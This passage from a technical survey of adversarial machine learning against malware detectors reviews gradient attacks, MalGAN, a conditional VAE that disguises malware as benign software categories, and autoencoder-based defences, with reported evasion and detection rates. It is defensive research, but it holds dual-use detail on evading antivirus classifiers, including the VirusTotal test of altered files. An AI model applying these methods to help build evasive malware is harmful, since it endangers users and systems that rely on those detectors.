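Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, tested four other ways to search for features to add. Two of them allow fractional feature values during the search. At each of 50 steps, they move every value by 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it between 0 and 1. After the last step, they round values above a threshold up to 1 and the rest down to 0, and restore every feature of the original malware. One uses the same threshold for all features, and the other draws a random threshold for each. The other two, the bit-wise attacks BGA and BCA, use only zeros and ones. At each step, BGA adds every feature for which the slope of the loss is at least the length of the gradient divided by √*m*, where *m* is the number of features, while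 BCA adds only the feature with the steepest slope. Both return the highest-loss vector found during the search.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues represented each Windows program as a record of which of 22,761 API calls it contained. Their undefended network missed 8.1% of the malware before any attack. It missed 99.7% after either rounding attack, BGA or the Grosse attack, but only 41.7% after BCA.

BCA's result is surprising because, with two labels, the slopes of the loss and of the benign probability rank the features in the same order, so BCA and the Grosse attack should choose the same additions. A possible reason is that BCA, as published, searches for the steepest change among removals as well as additions, but then cancels any removal. If a removal ranks first, the vector stays the same and the next step picks that removal again. When Li and colleagues ran both attacks with full access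 to their networks, the detection rates differed by less than half a percentage point, so BCA's surprising result probably comes from the implementation.

Projected gradient descent is another method from image research that gives features fractional values during the attack. Li and colleagues adapted it in 2020 to allow removals as well as additions. Each step shifts the vector in a direction that raises the loss, then resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. A feature that the attacker cannot remove therefore stays at 1. Because the slopes are close to zero when a network is confident, the attack rescales them before each step. One version changes only the feature with the steepest slope, another changes all features in proportion to their slopes, and a third changes them all by the same amount. A fourth uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the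 step sizes. At the end, the attack rounds each value to the nearest permitted one, so 0.6 becomes 1 and 0.4 becomes 0 if both are allowed.

With full access to the undefended network, the four versions cut the detection rate to between 0% and 3%. When Li and colleagues ran them on a surrogate model, the versions that move one feature or move all features equally still cut the rate to 0.25%, but the proportional version left it at 59% and the Adam version at 53%. Random changes let no malware evade detection.

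Rounding can undo a successful search. Suppose a search on the toy detector ends with *d* at 1, *e* at 0.45 and *f* at 0.6. The score is −0.02, which counts as benign. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 sets *e* to 0 and *f* to 1, which raises the score to 0.2. The detector then flags the app, even though adding *d* and *e* would have evaded it.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured how much this matters. Their rounding method sorts the features by how far the search moved them, changes them fully one at a time, and stops once the label flips. In the toy example it adds *d*, *f* and *e*, which evades detection but is one feature more than necessary. When they applied it to a standard image attack that tends to make many small fractional changes, all the malware evaded an undefended network, compared with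 49% for the better of two simpler rounding methods. A tester who rounds carelessly may therefore overestimate how robust a network is.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built the rounding into a new attack, σ-binary, which searches for the fewest changes that flip the label. They tested it on a network that used 10,000 Drebin features and apps from 2011 to 2018. All the malware evaded the undefended network. Half of it needed four changes or fewer, and about 95% needed at most ten. Grosse and colleagues needed more changes and succeeded less often, but they could only add manifest features, so the results aren't directly comparable.

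Recent work also tries to make the altered vectors harder to notice. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) penalizes gradient attacks for moving the vector statistically far from the original. The penalty is meant to avoid triggering monitors for drift, which is gradual change in the programs a detector receives.

### MalGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) uses this idea in an attack called MalGAN. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and can see the labels it assigns, but doesn't know what kind of model it is.

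MalGAN's generator takes a malicious program's vector and ten random numbers, which let it produce different versions of the same malware. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. MalGAN rounds these to 0 or 1 and marks a feature as present if it is in either the original vector or the rounded output, so the generator can add features but never remove them. For example, if the toy malware is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the rounded output is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the result is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

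The generator needs a gradient to train, and the real detector doesn't provide one. MalGAN instead trains a surrogate model, which Hu and Tan call the substitute detector, on the labels that the real detector gives to benign programs and altered malware. The generator learns to lower the malicious probability that the surrogate assigns. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the generator trains on its unrounded outputs for the features the malware lacks. Training alternates between the two networks, so the surrogate continues to train on the generator's newest vectors.

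Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious, and represented each by 160 API calls. They attacked six kinds of detector, including a neural network, decision trees and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). Before the attack, the detectors flagged between 92% and 96% of the malware in the test set. Afterwards, none flagged more than 0.2%. When MalGAN and the detectors trained on different programs, decision trees flagged the most malware after the attack, at 2.1%. The neural network flagged none of it in either case.

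For comparison, Hu and Tan ran the Grosse attack on a surrogate of the random forest, and the forest still detected 91% of the altered test malware. The surrogate was trained on unaltered programs and predicted the forest's classifications poorly on altered ones. With a surrogate retrained on altered malware, the attack lowered the forest's detection rate to 46% on the training set but only to 90% on the test set.

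Hu and Tan also retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output, and it then flagged all of those altered vectors. When they retrained MalGAN against the new forest, detection fell back to 0% within one pass through the data. They repeated this for ten rounds, with the same result each time. They do not report false positive rates, so it is unclear whether the retrained forest had learned to recognise altered malware or was also flagging many more benign programs.

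The main objection to MalGAN is that it produces vectors, not programs. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) and *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) point out that Hu and Tan give no method for turning the vectors back into Windows programs. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), however, studies malicious PDF files and treats MalGAN as a realisable attack because someone could add the objects that correspond to the new features. That is plausible for a detector that only checks which objects a file contains. For programs, it is less certain that the result would have the intended vector, because of the side-effect features Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

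The objection also affects the claim that MalGAN is a black-box attack. Hu and Tan's detectors accepted vectors, but a commercial detector accepts programs, so the attacker would have to build a program to get each label. In the experiment with shared training data, MalGAN had about 32,000 malicious programs to alter in each pass. Detection by the random forest approached zero around the 40th pass, which implies that the attack needed about 1.3 million labels for altered malware to get that far.

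Later versions changed the design more than the type of evidence. Aryal and colleagues describe a version by Kawai and others that trains on a single malicious program and uses more API calls. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) adds a second detector to the training but still represents programs as feature vectors. According to *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), other successors work on short byte sequences or combine GANs with large language models.

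### Knowledge, number of changes and missing evidence

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Features changed | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse attack | The whole network | 10 to 18 added on average, at most 20 | That the altered apps run |
| Rounding attacks and BGA | The whole network | Additions without a fixed limit | That a program could hold all the added calls and still work |
| Projected gradient descent | The whole network, or the training data and feature list | Additions and removals without a fixed limit | That malware survives the removals |
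| σ-binary | The whole network | Median of 4 | That matching apps exist |
| MalGAN | The feature list and the detector's labels | Additions without a fixed limit | That matching programs exist, and that a real detector would answer enough queries |

Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, tested how much an attacker's knowledge matters when attacking a network from the security company McAfee. The network used 491 features, each a count of how often a program made a certain API call, scaled to between 0 and 1. Their attack is closely related to the Grosse attack and also only adds calls. An attacker with full knowledge cut the detection rate to 9.9% by changing 12 features. An attacker who knew the features but not the network or its training data used a surrogate and cut the rate to 14.7% by changing two features. Keeping the scaling secret protected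 the detector far better than keeping the network secret. When the attacker didn't know how the counts were scaled and trained the surrogate on zeros and ones, the detector still flagged 69.5% of the malware.

An independent comparison, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019), gave less consistent results. It ran the attacks on 500 selected Drebin features and on a small dataset of 398 apps described by 330 permissions. The table gives the share of malware that evaded the undefended networks, including malware they would have missed even without an attack.

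| Attack | Drebin | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Grosse attack | 32.8% | 100% |
| Either rounding attack | 15.0% | 100% |
| BGA | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| BCA | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| MalGAN | 0% | 77.1% |

MalGAN changed an average of 227 features on Drebin and 164 on the permissions data. On Drebin, it made the malware easier to detect. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that a more complex generator or surrogate might have done better. They also trained MalGAN against a network with two hidden layers, whereas the victim network had four, so the vectors MalGAN produced may have transferred badly.

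They attribute the low Drebin figures overall to the selection of only 500 features, which gave the attacks fewer features to change. Grosse and colleagues, however, had found that shorter feature lists usually made evasion easier. BGA's failure on both datasets is also hard to attribute to the networks, because the same attack reduced an undefended network's detection rate to zero in Li and colleagues' white-box test on 10,000 Drebin features.

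## Experiments in which an autoencoder chooses the changes

The Grosse attack adds one feature at a time and recomputes the slopes after each addition, so it can end with a combination of features that no benign program has. An autoencoder trained on benign programs learns which features tend to occur together in them, so it can propose a whole set of additions that fit together in one pass. Training takes time, but afterwards an attacker can process each new malicious program without another search. An attacker can also shift the numbers in the autoencoder's code slightly in any direction, which is impossible with a zero-or-one feature or the letters of a file name.

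MalGAN also produces all its changes at once, but its generator learns only to lower a surrogate's malicious score. The variational autoencoders (VAEs) in this section learn both to fool a surrogate and to produce plausible data.

### A conditional VAE that imitates a kind of software

*Learning to Look Benign*, published by a team at Vilnius University in May 2026, tests such an attack on Windows programs. Most studies treat benign software as a single class, but the Vilnius team divided it into office tools, development tools, multimedia software, security tools and administration tools. Their attacker tries to make the detector mistake malware for a specific category. They suggest that a system might trust a file more if it looks like a security tool, though they haven't tested this. In an earlier paper, *Improving Malware Detection by Analyzing Similarities of Multi-Category Benign Software*,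 Čypas, Dautartas and colleagues reported a preliminary finding that a classifier detected less malware after they added features from the benign category that the malware most resembled.

The dataset contains 3,799 programs, 678 of them malicious. A program imports an operating-system function by listing it as one it may call. Each feature vector has 2,713 entries, one for each function that at least one program in the dataset imports. The average malicious program imports 111 functions.

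The detector combines four models by weighted vote. Two are random forests and two are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features as the toy detector does. One model of each kind takes the raw vector as input, and the other takes a 128-number summary that a neural network computes from it. The detector assigned 85% of the test programs to the correct class out of six and caught 87.5% of the malware. The paper gives no false positive rate.

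The team trained a second detector of the same design on benign programs only and used it to choose a target category for each malicious program. This detector has no malware class, so it assigns each malicious program to the benign category that the program most resembles. The attacker then has less to change than with an arbitrary target.

Random forests have no gradient, so the team trained a neural network as a surrogate, using the probabilities that the detector assigns to all six classes. These contain more information than the final label. For example, if a program has a 60% probability of being malware and a 30% probability of being a security tool, the label "malware" omits its similarity to security tools. The surrogate classified 84.6% of the test programs correctly, almost as many as the detector. Training one model on another's probabilities is called distillation, which Grosse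 and colleagues had tried as a defence.

A conditional VAE is a VAE that also receives a label, in this case the target category. The encoder turns the malware's vector and the category into a distribution over codes. The decoder receives a code, the category and the original vector, and gives each feature *j* a score *s<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1 for how useful it would be to add. The attack combines the scores with the original vector **x** as follows:

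*x̃<sub>j</sub>* = *x<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *x<sub>j</sub>*) *s<sub>j</sub>*.

If the program already has the feature, *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 and the result is 1, whatever the score. If the feature is absent, the result equals the score. The decoder can therefore add features but never remove them. The attack then adds the *k* absent features with the highest scores, where *k* is the attacker's budget. Suppose the decoder gives *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* in the toy example scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. With a budget of two, the attack adds *e* and *d*, and the malware evades the toy detector.

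Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

*L* = λ<sub>r</sub> *L*<sub>rec</sub> + β *L*<sub>KL</sub> + λ<sub>s</sub> *L*<sub>sp</sub> + λ<sub>c</sub> *L*<sub>cls</sub>.

*L*<sub>rec</sub> compares the scores of the absent features with the features of a randomly chosen program from the target category, so the decoder learns what such software imports. *L*<sub>KL</sub> is the usual VAE penalty on the codes. *L*<sub>sp</sub> is the sum of the scores for absent features, so the decoder learns to give high scores to only a few of them. *L*<sub>cls</sub> is large when the surrogate does not place the altered vector in the target category.

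During the attack, the team uses the average code instead of a random draw, so each malicious program gets one fixed ranking of additions. The attack therefore doesn't use a VAE's ability to generate varied examples. The paper doesn't compare the conditional VAE with a plain autoencoder, so it's unclear how much the variational part contributes.

### Results against the detector and two baselines

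The team compared the attack with two simpler ones that add the same number of features. One adds the functions that programs in the target category import most often, and the other adds functions at random. The table shows the detection rate under attack, averaged over 20 runs of the whole experiment.

| Features added | Conditional VAE | Most common functions | Random functions |
|---|---|---|---|
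| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 30 | 15.8% | 61.3% | 86.6% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Adding 20 selected features let about two thirds of the previously detected malware evade the detector. Adding random features had almost no effect on evasion, so the choice of features matters far more than their number.

It is less clear that the autoencoder caused the conditional VAE's lead over the frequency method. The frequency method adds the same functions to all malware with the same target and doesn't use the surrogate. The conditional VAE chooses additions for each program and trains against the surrogate, a close copy of the detector. Either difference could explain the lead. A gradient attack on the same surrogate would have been a more informative comparison. The team left out earlier attacks because those attacks distinguish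 only malicious from benign programs and work on different kinds of features. That reason is weak for the Grosse attack, which could follow the gradient of the target category's probability.

The results also varied a lot between runs. With 20 additions the standard deviation was 18 percentage points, so an attacker who trained the model only once could do much better or much worse than the average. Each run tested about 100 malicious programs.

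Of the malware that evaded detection with 20 additions, 99% was classified in the intended category. This figure overstates the attack's precision, because random additions reached 84%. The detector would have missed almost all the malware in that 84% anyway, and this malware already looked like the target category because the team had chosen the targets by resemblance.

The team describes the attacker as grey-box, someone who knows the features and representative training data but not the detector's weights. The attacker in the experiment had more access than that. The surrogate learned from the detector's own training set and the detector's probabilities for every program in it, and the team tuned the conditional VAE by measuring how well it fooled the detector. They acknowledge that they don't know how well the attack would work for someone who can only submit programs and see the detector's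 answers.

### Ten files on VirusTotal

Unlike most attacks on feature vectors, this one was tested on a few actual files. The team added 50 imports to each of ten malicious programs and submitted the original and altered versions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. On average, 48.7 of about 71 engines flagged an original and 22.3 flagged its altered version. The reduction per file ranged from 31% to 75%, with a mean of 54.5%. The team hadn't trained the attack against any of these engines, so the results are some evidence that it transfers to commercial products.

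At least 12 engines still flagged every altered file. The test also had no control group. Some engines look for byte signatures, which any change to a file may break, so randomly chosen imports might have caused some of the drop too. The paper argues that the programs still work because their original imports remain available, but it doesn't report running them.

The team also acknowledges that the attack affects only the static list of imports, so dynamic analysis could still catch the malware. They tested only one dataset and one kind of feature, and leave other malware families and finer categories of software to later work.

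### Adding connections to a graph

*IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) combines a VAE with MalGAN's training method. The paper cites nothing newer than 2022, so the experiments probably predate its publication by a few years.

The detector represents an Android app as a graph. Each node is an API call, and a connection between two nodes means that both calls occur in the same block of code. A feature vector records only which calls an app makes, not which ones occur together. The detector is a graph neural network, which updates its description of each node using the descriptions of connected nodes, then averages all the node descriptions into a short summary of the app.

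The attack first mixes the malware's graph with half the nodes and connections of a randomly chosen benign app. The encoder gives each node a code, and the decoder connects nodes with almost identical codes. The attack then discards every connection that never occurs in the training apps and restores all the malware's original connections. A surrogate provides the gradient, as in MalGAN.

Yumlembam and colleagues tested the attack on Drebin and on CICMalDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2020. The table gives the detection rates for a detector that uses only the graph.

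| Attacker's knowledge | CICMalDroid | Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.2% | 79.9% |
| All the data, surrogate of the same type | 11.3% | 52.5% |
| All the data, surrogate of a different type | 15.4% | 55.2% |
| 30% of the data, surrogate of the same type | 30.1% | 60.3% |

Using the wrong type of surrogate weakened the attack only a little, less than having less data did. Yumlembam and colleagues also attacked a detector that combines the graph with an app's permissions and intents, which the attack doesn't change. This detector still caught 47.7% of the malware on CICMalDroid and 65.6% on Drebin. They suggest that Drebin was harder to attack because it contains more apps. But malware also makes up 77% of the CICMalDroid apps they used and 10% of the Drebin apps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

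The attack produces only graphs. Keeping only connections that occur in some real app makes a graph more plausible, but doesn't guarantee that anyone could build an app by adding all of those connections to the malware without side effects.

Retraining on the altered graphs brought the detectors back close to their original performance, except for the graph-only detector on Drebin, which afterwards caught 71% of the malware, down from 80%. Yumlembam and colleagues conclude that retraining makes the detectors more resilient, but they don't report training the attack again on the retrained detectors. When Hu and Tan did that with MalGAN, detection fell back to zero every time.

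### Shifting an autoencoder's code

An autoencoder can also help an attacker change text. In *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*, Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021) attacked a classifier that labels a program by the names of the files it opens or creates when it runs in an emulator. Malware authors already randomise such names to avoid detection. There are too many possible names to try them all, and letters are discrete, so an attack can't follow a gradient from one letter to another. Galovic and colleagues searched among an autoencoder's codes instead.

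Their autoencoder is plain, neither variational nor denoising. The encoder compresses each name into a code of 128 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the name character by character with about 98% accuracy. The classifier takes the codes of all the names a program uses and assigns the program one label. The attacker has full access to the classifier, computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the codes, and shifts them in the direction that raises the loss. The decoder then turns the shifted codes into new names.

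A shifted code may fool the classifier even though the decoded name does not. The detector never receives the shifted code. It receives a name, which it has to encode again, and the new code can differ from the shifted one because the encoder and decoder are not exact inverses. If *F* is the encoder, *G* the decoder, *C* the classifier, **z** the original code and **δ** the shift, it is possible that

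*C*(**z** + **δ**) = benign, but *C*(*F*(*G*(**z** + **δ**))) = malicious.

Suppose a code is a single number and every possible name has a whole number as its code. The decoder outputs the name with the nearest code. The classifier labels codes above 2.7 malicious, and the original name has code 3. Shifting the code to 2.6 changes the label to benign, but the decoder turns 2.6 back into the original name, and the detector flags it again. The attacker has to shift the code below 2.5 to get a different name. Attacks that round fractional features to 0 or 1 can fail for the same reason.

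Galovic and colleagues therefore decode the names after every step, encode them again, and count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the result. *LatentPoison* (2017), an early study of tampering with autoencoder codes, also judged success on the decoded output. It also required this output to be indistinguishable from the output of untampered codes.

Depending on its settings, the attack succeeded in 56% to 87% of cases. It changed an amount of text equal to 12% of the original length at the least successful setting, 17% at a setting that succeeded in 77% of cases, and 37% at the most successful. The paper doesn't give separate results for malware and benign programs. It also doesn't check that programs would work with the new names, although malware cannot rename a system library it depends on as it can its own temporary file.

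The study's main purpose was adversarial training. Galovic and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on shifted codes and another on the names decoded from them. They then attacked both sets, using changes worked out on either the original classifier or the trained classifier under attack.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Withstood attacks made on the original classifier | Withstood attacks made on itself |
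|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| With shifted codes | 91.8% | 90.0% | 65.4% |
| With decoded names | 91.2% | 95.2% | 85.1% |

The paper describes the attack figures as the attacker's success rates, but its conclusions make sense only if higher numbers mean more robustness. If they do, training on decoded names scored 5 points higher than training on shifted codes against attacks made on the original classifier, and 20 points higher against attacks made on the retrained classifiers, which are the harder test. Both methods reduced accuracy by a similar amount. Decoded names likely helped more because many shifted codes don't correspond to any name, so a classifier trained on them learns to resist inputs it will never receive.

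The test programs were newer than the training programs, so the test is more realistic than one using a random split. But the data belong to an antivirus company, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The attacks also searched only among names that this autoencoder could produce, so a classifier that withstands them may still fail against an attacker who edits the characters directly.

*Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware campaigns, describes practical problems with training on generated attacks. Checking that altered programs still work takes a long time. If only a few samples of a new kind of malware exist, a generator may produce too few variants or variants that are too similar. The generator also needs a well-trained detector to attack, and defenders rarely have one early in a campaign.

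### Attacks with denoising autoencoders

Li and colleagues use DAEs for defence, but DAEs have rarely been used in attacks. One exception is *Towards Malware Classifiers Robust to Adversarial Malware*, a science-fair project by three high-school students, Baviskar, Mohapatra and Phung. They used a DAE to generate extra bytes for malicious programs. The DAE imitates the Carlini–Wagner attack, a method from image research that searches for a small change to flip the label.

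The students generated five sets of 500 examples and tested them on four classifiers. Their abstract gives no evasion rates. It reports that the five sets did not differ significantly in how much they reduced accuracy, which could be true whether the reductions were large or small. The project therefore provides no usable evidence on how much a DAE helps an attacker.

In theory, an attacker could use a DAE trained only on benign programs to move a malicious vector toward common benign ones, much as the toy denoiser did after the attacker's third addition. The DAE would also tend to remove features that benign programs rarely have, so the attacker would need to restrict it to additions, as the Vilnius team did with their decoder.

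Diffusion models, a related technique, learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2026) applies one to malware and describes this as a first for the field, but its aim is to produce synthetic malware data, not to evade a detector. The model generates a single vector per program, modelled on the average of a real program's instruction vectors. Averaging discards the order of the instructions, so nobody could turn the output back into a working program.

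## Experiments with a denoising autoencoder trained into the classifier

A defender can train a denoising autoencoder (DAE) and a classifier as one network, instead of placing the DAE in front of a finished classifier. The classifier's first layers then also serve as the DAE's encoder, so learning to repair damaged vectors also affects what the classifier responds to. Researchers in Nanjing and San Antonio tested such joint networks on Android malware in 2018 and 2020. They also trained networks without some of the parts, so readers can estimate how much the DAE contributes.

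### Hashing before denoising

The earlier design, *HashTran-DNN* (Li, Baral and colleagues, 2018), puts a layer of locality-preserving hash functions between the feature vector and the network. A hash function converts an input into a code, and a locality-preserving one usually gives similar inputs the same code. The hashes used to verify downloaded files, by contrast, change completely if a single bit of the file changes.

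In the simpler of two versions, each hash reads a few randomly chosen features and ignores the rest. Suppose one hash reads *b* and *f* in the toy example. The malware (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gets the code (1, 0), and it keeps that code after the attacker adds *d* and *e*. A hash that reads *a* and *e* changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). If the attacker changes a fraction *q* of all features and a hash reads *K* of them, the hash stays the same with probability

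(1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

One of the tested networks had 256 hashes that each used 128 of the 13,596 features. Adding ten features leaves each hash unchanged with 91% probability, so on average about 233 of the 256 hashes stay the same.

That average assumes that the attacker's choices are unrelated to the features the hashes use. The defender picks those features once, before training, so an attacker with full access could look them up and add the ones that the most hashes use.

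The other version uses small decision trees. Each tree learns from about 116 randomly chosen features and sorts programs into eight groups by checking three features in turn. The tree's output is eight digits, with a 1 for the program's group and 0 for the others. Adding a feature that the tree doesn't check doesn't change its output. Trees also have no gradient, one of the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified, so a test that relied on gradients through them would prove little.

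The DAE receives the hashed program with a few digits flipped at random and learns to rebuild the undamaged version. Training minimises

classification error + *λ* × reconstruction error,

where *λ* sets how much the reconstruction counts. When the network is in use, the DAE also works as a filter. If it rebuilds a program badly, the detector rejects the program as adversarial without classifying it. Li, Baral and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of unaltered validation programs passed.

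### Four grey-box attacks on HashTran-DNN

The experiments used 49,829 malicious and 48,406 benign apps from Koodous, an Android malware analysis platform. The attacker knew the training data and the features, trained a surrogate model with three hidden layers, and could add any of 11,863 features but remove none. Li, Baral and colleagues ran four attacks on 500 malicious apps and managed to rebuild 496 of them with the added features:

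- The saliency-map attack, on which Grosse and colleagues based theirs, adds the features that most increase the benign score.
- The density attack follows the gradient too, but also moves the vector toward regions where benign apps are common.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label.
- The mimicry attack imitates 60 benign apps in turn and keeps the version that best fools the surrogate.

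The experiments compared HashTran-DNN with two other defences. Random feature nullification sets about 30% of the features to zero at random, during both training and use, so that the attacker can't predict which added features will affect the result. The adversarially trained network was trained on adversarial examples from the saliency-map attack, with up to ten added features. The table shows detection rates when the first three attacks could add up to 30 features and mimicry could add any number.

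| Defence | Saliency map | Density | Carlini–Wagner | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Random feature nullification | 40.1% | 12.2% | 35.7% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.4% |
| HashTran-DNN, sampled features | 100% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 88.3% |
| HashTran-DNN, trees | 96.8% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

All five networks classified about 92% of unaltered programs correctly. Nullification helped little against the attacks. HashTran-DNN roughly matched adversarial training on the first three attacks and beat it on mimicry, although it was not trained on any programs altered by an attack.

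The network did benefit from the attacks in another way, because Li, Baral and colleagues chose several settings, including *λ* for the sampled-feature version, by checking how well it detected these same attacks. A defender facing an unknown attack couldn't do that. The detection rates also look better than they would on typical malware. The tree version missed 13.6% of ordinary malware in the test set but at most 7% of the attacked apps, probably because the surrogate had recognised the attacked apps as malicious to begin with.

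The DAE's contribution depended on the hash. When the hash used trees and the attacks could add up to ten features, the DAE raised detection by only one to three points against the first three attacks, but from 74.1% to 92.9% against mimicry. When the hash used sampled features, the DAE added between 21 and 35 points against all four. For a network with a DAE but no hashing, the detection rate fell sharply when the attacks could add up to 30 features and recovered when they could add more. Li, Baral and colleagues attribute this to the DAE being unreliable against small changes but good at filtering out large ones.

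This would also explain the strong result on mimicry. Because the attacker could only add features, a disguised app kept all its malicious features and gained many benign ones, an unusual combination. An attacker who could also hide features would produce a more ordinary vector, which the filter might pass.

Li, Baral and colleagues didn't run a white-box test and list one as future work. Their attacker didn't know about the hashes or the filter. An attacker who knew about both could look for changes that lower the malicious score and keep the reconstruction error under the threshold. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey by members of the same team, concludes that rejecting altered files as outliers works against black-box and grey-box attacks but not against white-box ones.

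### Training the autoencoder and the classifier in turn

The later framework, which Li and colleagues developed for a blind challenge and tested on Drebin in 2020, uses no hashing or filter. It labels every program, and the DAE influences those labels only through its effect on the classifier's weights. This arrangement is clearest in the first version of the work, from December 2018, which builds the classifier from the DAE's encoder and an output layer and uses the decoder only for training.

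Training repeats these steps for each batch of 128 programs:

1. It adds salt-and-pepper noise to each vector by picking a small share of the entries at random and setting them to 0 or 1.
2. It attacks the current classifier with the Adam version of projected gradient descent for 100 steps, staying within the manipulation set, and rounds the result to a valid vector.
3. It passes the noisy and the attacked vectors through the DAE, measures how far each reconstruction is from the clean vector, and updates the DAE's weights to reduce the sum of the two errors.
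4. It passes the clean and the attacked vectors through the classifier and updates the classifier's weights to reduce *L*(clean) + *L*(attacked), where *L* is the classification loss with the true label.

If the attack turns the toy malware (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), step 3 trains the DAE to restore the original vector, and step 4 trains the classifier to label both vectors as malicious. The two networks share the encoder, so both steps update its weights.

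Step 4 on its own is adversarial training. It protects best against attacks that resemble the simulated one, and the Adam attack tends to change many features at once. The DAE's random noise doesn't depend on any attack, so it could help against changes the simulation doesn't produce.

The full framework averages the probabilities from five such networks. Li and colleagues proposed giving each network a different random subset of features, which would force the networks to rely on different evidence. On Drebin, they instead trained all five on the complete data and feature list, based on preliminary tests. The networks therefore differed mainly in their random starting weights, and an attack that fools one is likely to fool others.

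### Errors without an attack

Li and colleagues first measured each network's errors on unaltered apps. The last column below applies those rates to the earlier example of an app store where 1% of apps are malicious.

| Network | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.68% | 0.32% | 75% |
| DAE | 3.25% | 0.45% | 68% |
| Adversarial training | 3.25% | 1.78% | 35% |
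| Adversarial training and DAE | 3.25% | 1.69% | 37% |
| Ensemble of five | 2.46% | 2.46% | 29% |

The false positive rate of the ensemble is nearly eight times that of the plain network. For a store that screens 100,000 apps, that means about 2,440 false alarms instead of 317, in return for catching 12 more malicious apps. Most of the increase comes from adversarial training, and the ensemble adds the rest. The DAE changes the rate much less, raising it by 0.13 percentage points when added to the plain network and slightly lowering it when added to adversarial training.

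Li and colleagues attribute the increase to training on altered malware, which makes the network detect malware across a larger region of the feature space, including where some unusual benign apps lie. Overall accuracy hardly shows the problem, since it falls only from 99.28% to 97.54%.

### Detection under attack

The attacks used 800 malicious apps from the test set. In the grey-box tests, where the attacker worked on a surrogate model, the ensemble flagged an average of 98.5% of the altered vectors over 11 attacks. The adversarially trained network flagged every altered vector in seven of those attacks, although it had flagged only 97% of the same malware unaltered. The altered vectors were apparently easier to recognise than the originals, so these attacks were a poor test of the defence.

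The white-box tests were harder. The table gives the detection rate for each attack. The fast gradient sign method changes every permitted feature in one large step. The mimicry attack imitates ten benign apps and keeps the version that evades detection with the fewest changes. PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

| White-box attack | Plain | DAE | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and DAE | Ensemble of five |
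|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 11.63% | 40.88% | 68.25% | 69.13% | 79.75% |
| Grosse attack | 0% | 35.50% | 60.75% | 81.13% | 91.75% |
| BCA | 0% | 35.38% | 61.13% | 81.50% | 91.75% |
| PGD, one feature per step | 0% | 51.00% | 69.50% | 81.25% | 88.50% |
| PGD, in proportion to the slopes | 3.00% | 89.75% | 93.63% | 91.13% | 91.63% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 0% | 35.38% | 90.38% | 85.50% | 73.63% |
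| PGD, Adam | 1.13% | 88.25% | 95.13% | 92.88% | 90.00% |
| BGA | 0% | 74.00% | 97.00% | 96.50% | 97.50% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0% | 96.88% | 97.00% | 96.50% | 97.75% |

The ensemble averages 89.1% over these nine attacks, the figure Li and colleagues report in their abstract. An attacker with full access has no reason to use the weaker attacks, so the lowest rate in each column is more informative. It is 0% for the plain network, 35% for the DAE, 61% for adversarial training, 69% for the two together and 74% for the ensemble.

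Even these figures are upper estimates of robustness, because the attacks didn't always find the best change available. The version of PGD that changes one feature per step is the same as BCA except that it can also remove features, so it should evade detection at least as often. Yet the DAE network flagged 51% of the malware after this attack and only 35% after BCA.

No attack worked better on the DAE networks through a surrogate than with full access, so their results lack the pattern that revealed gradient masking in the adversarially regularized network. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out masking.

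As in most such studies, the attacks altered vectors, and the team tried out only a handful of the corresponding apps in an emulator.

### Where the ensemble does worse

Under PGD in the maximum norm, each added component lowers the detection rate. Adversarial training alone detects 90.4% of the malware, adding the DAE lowers this to 85.5%, and combining five networks lowers it to 73.6%. The order is the same under the Adam attack, but the differences are smaller.

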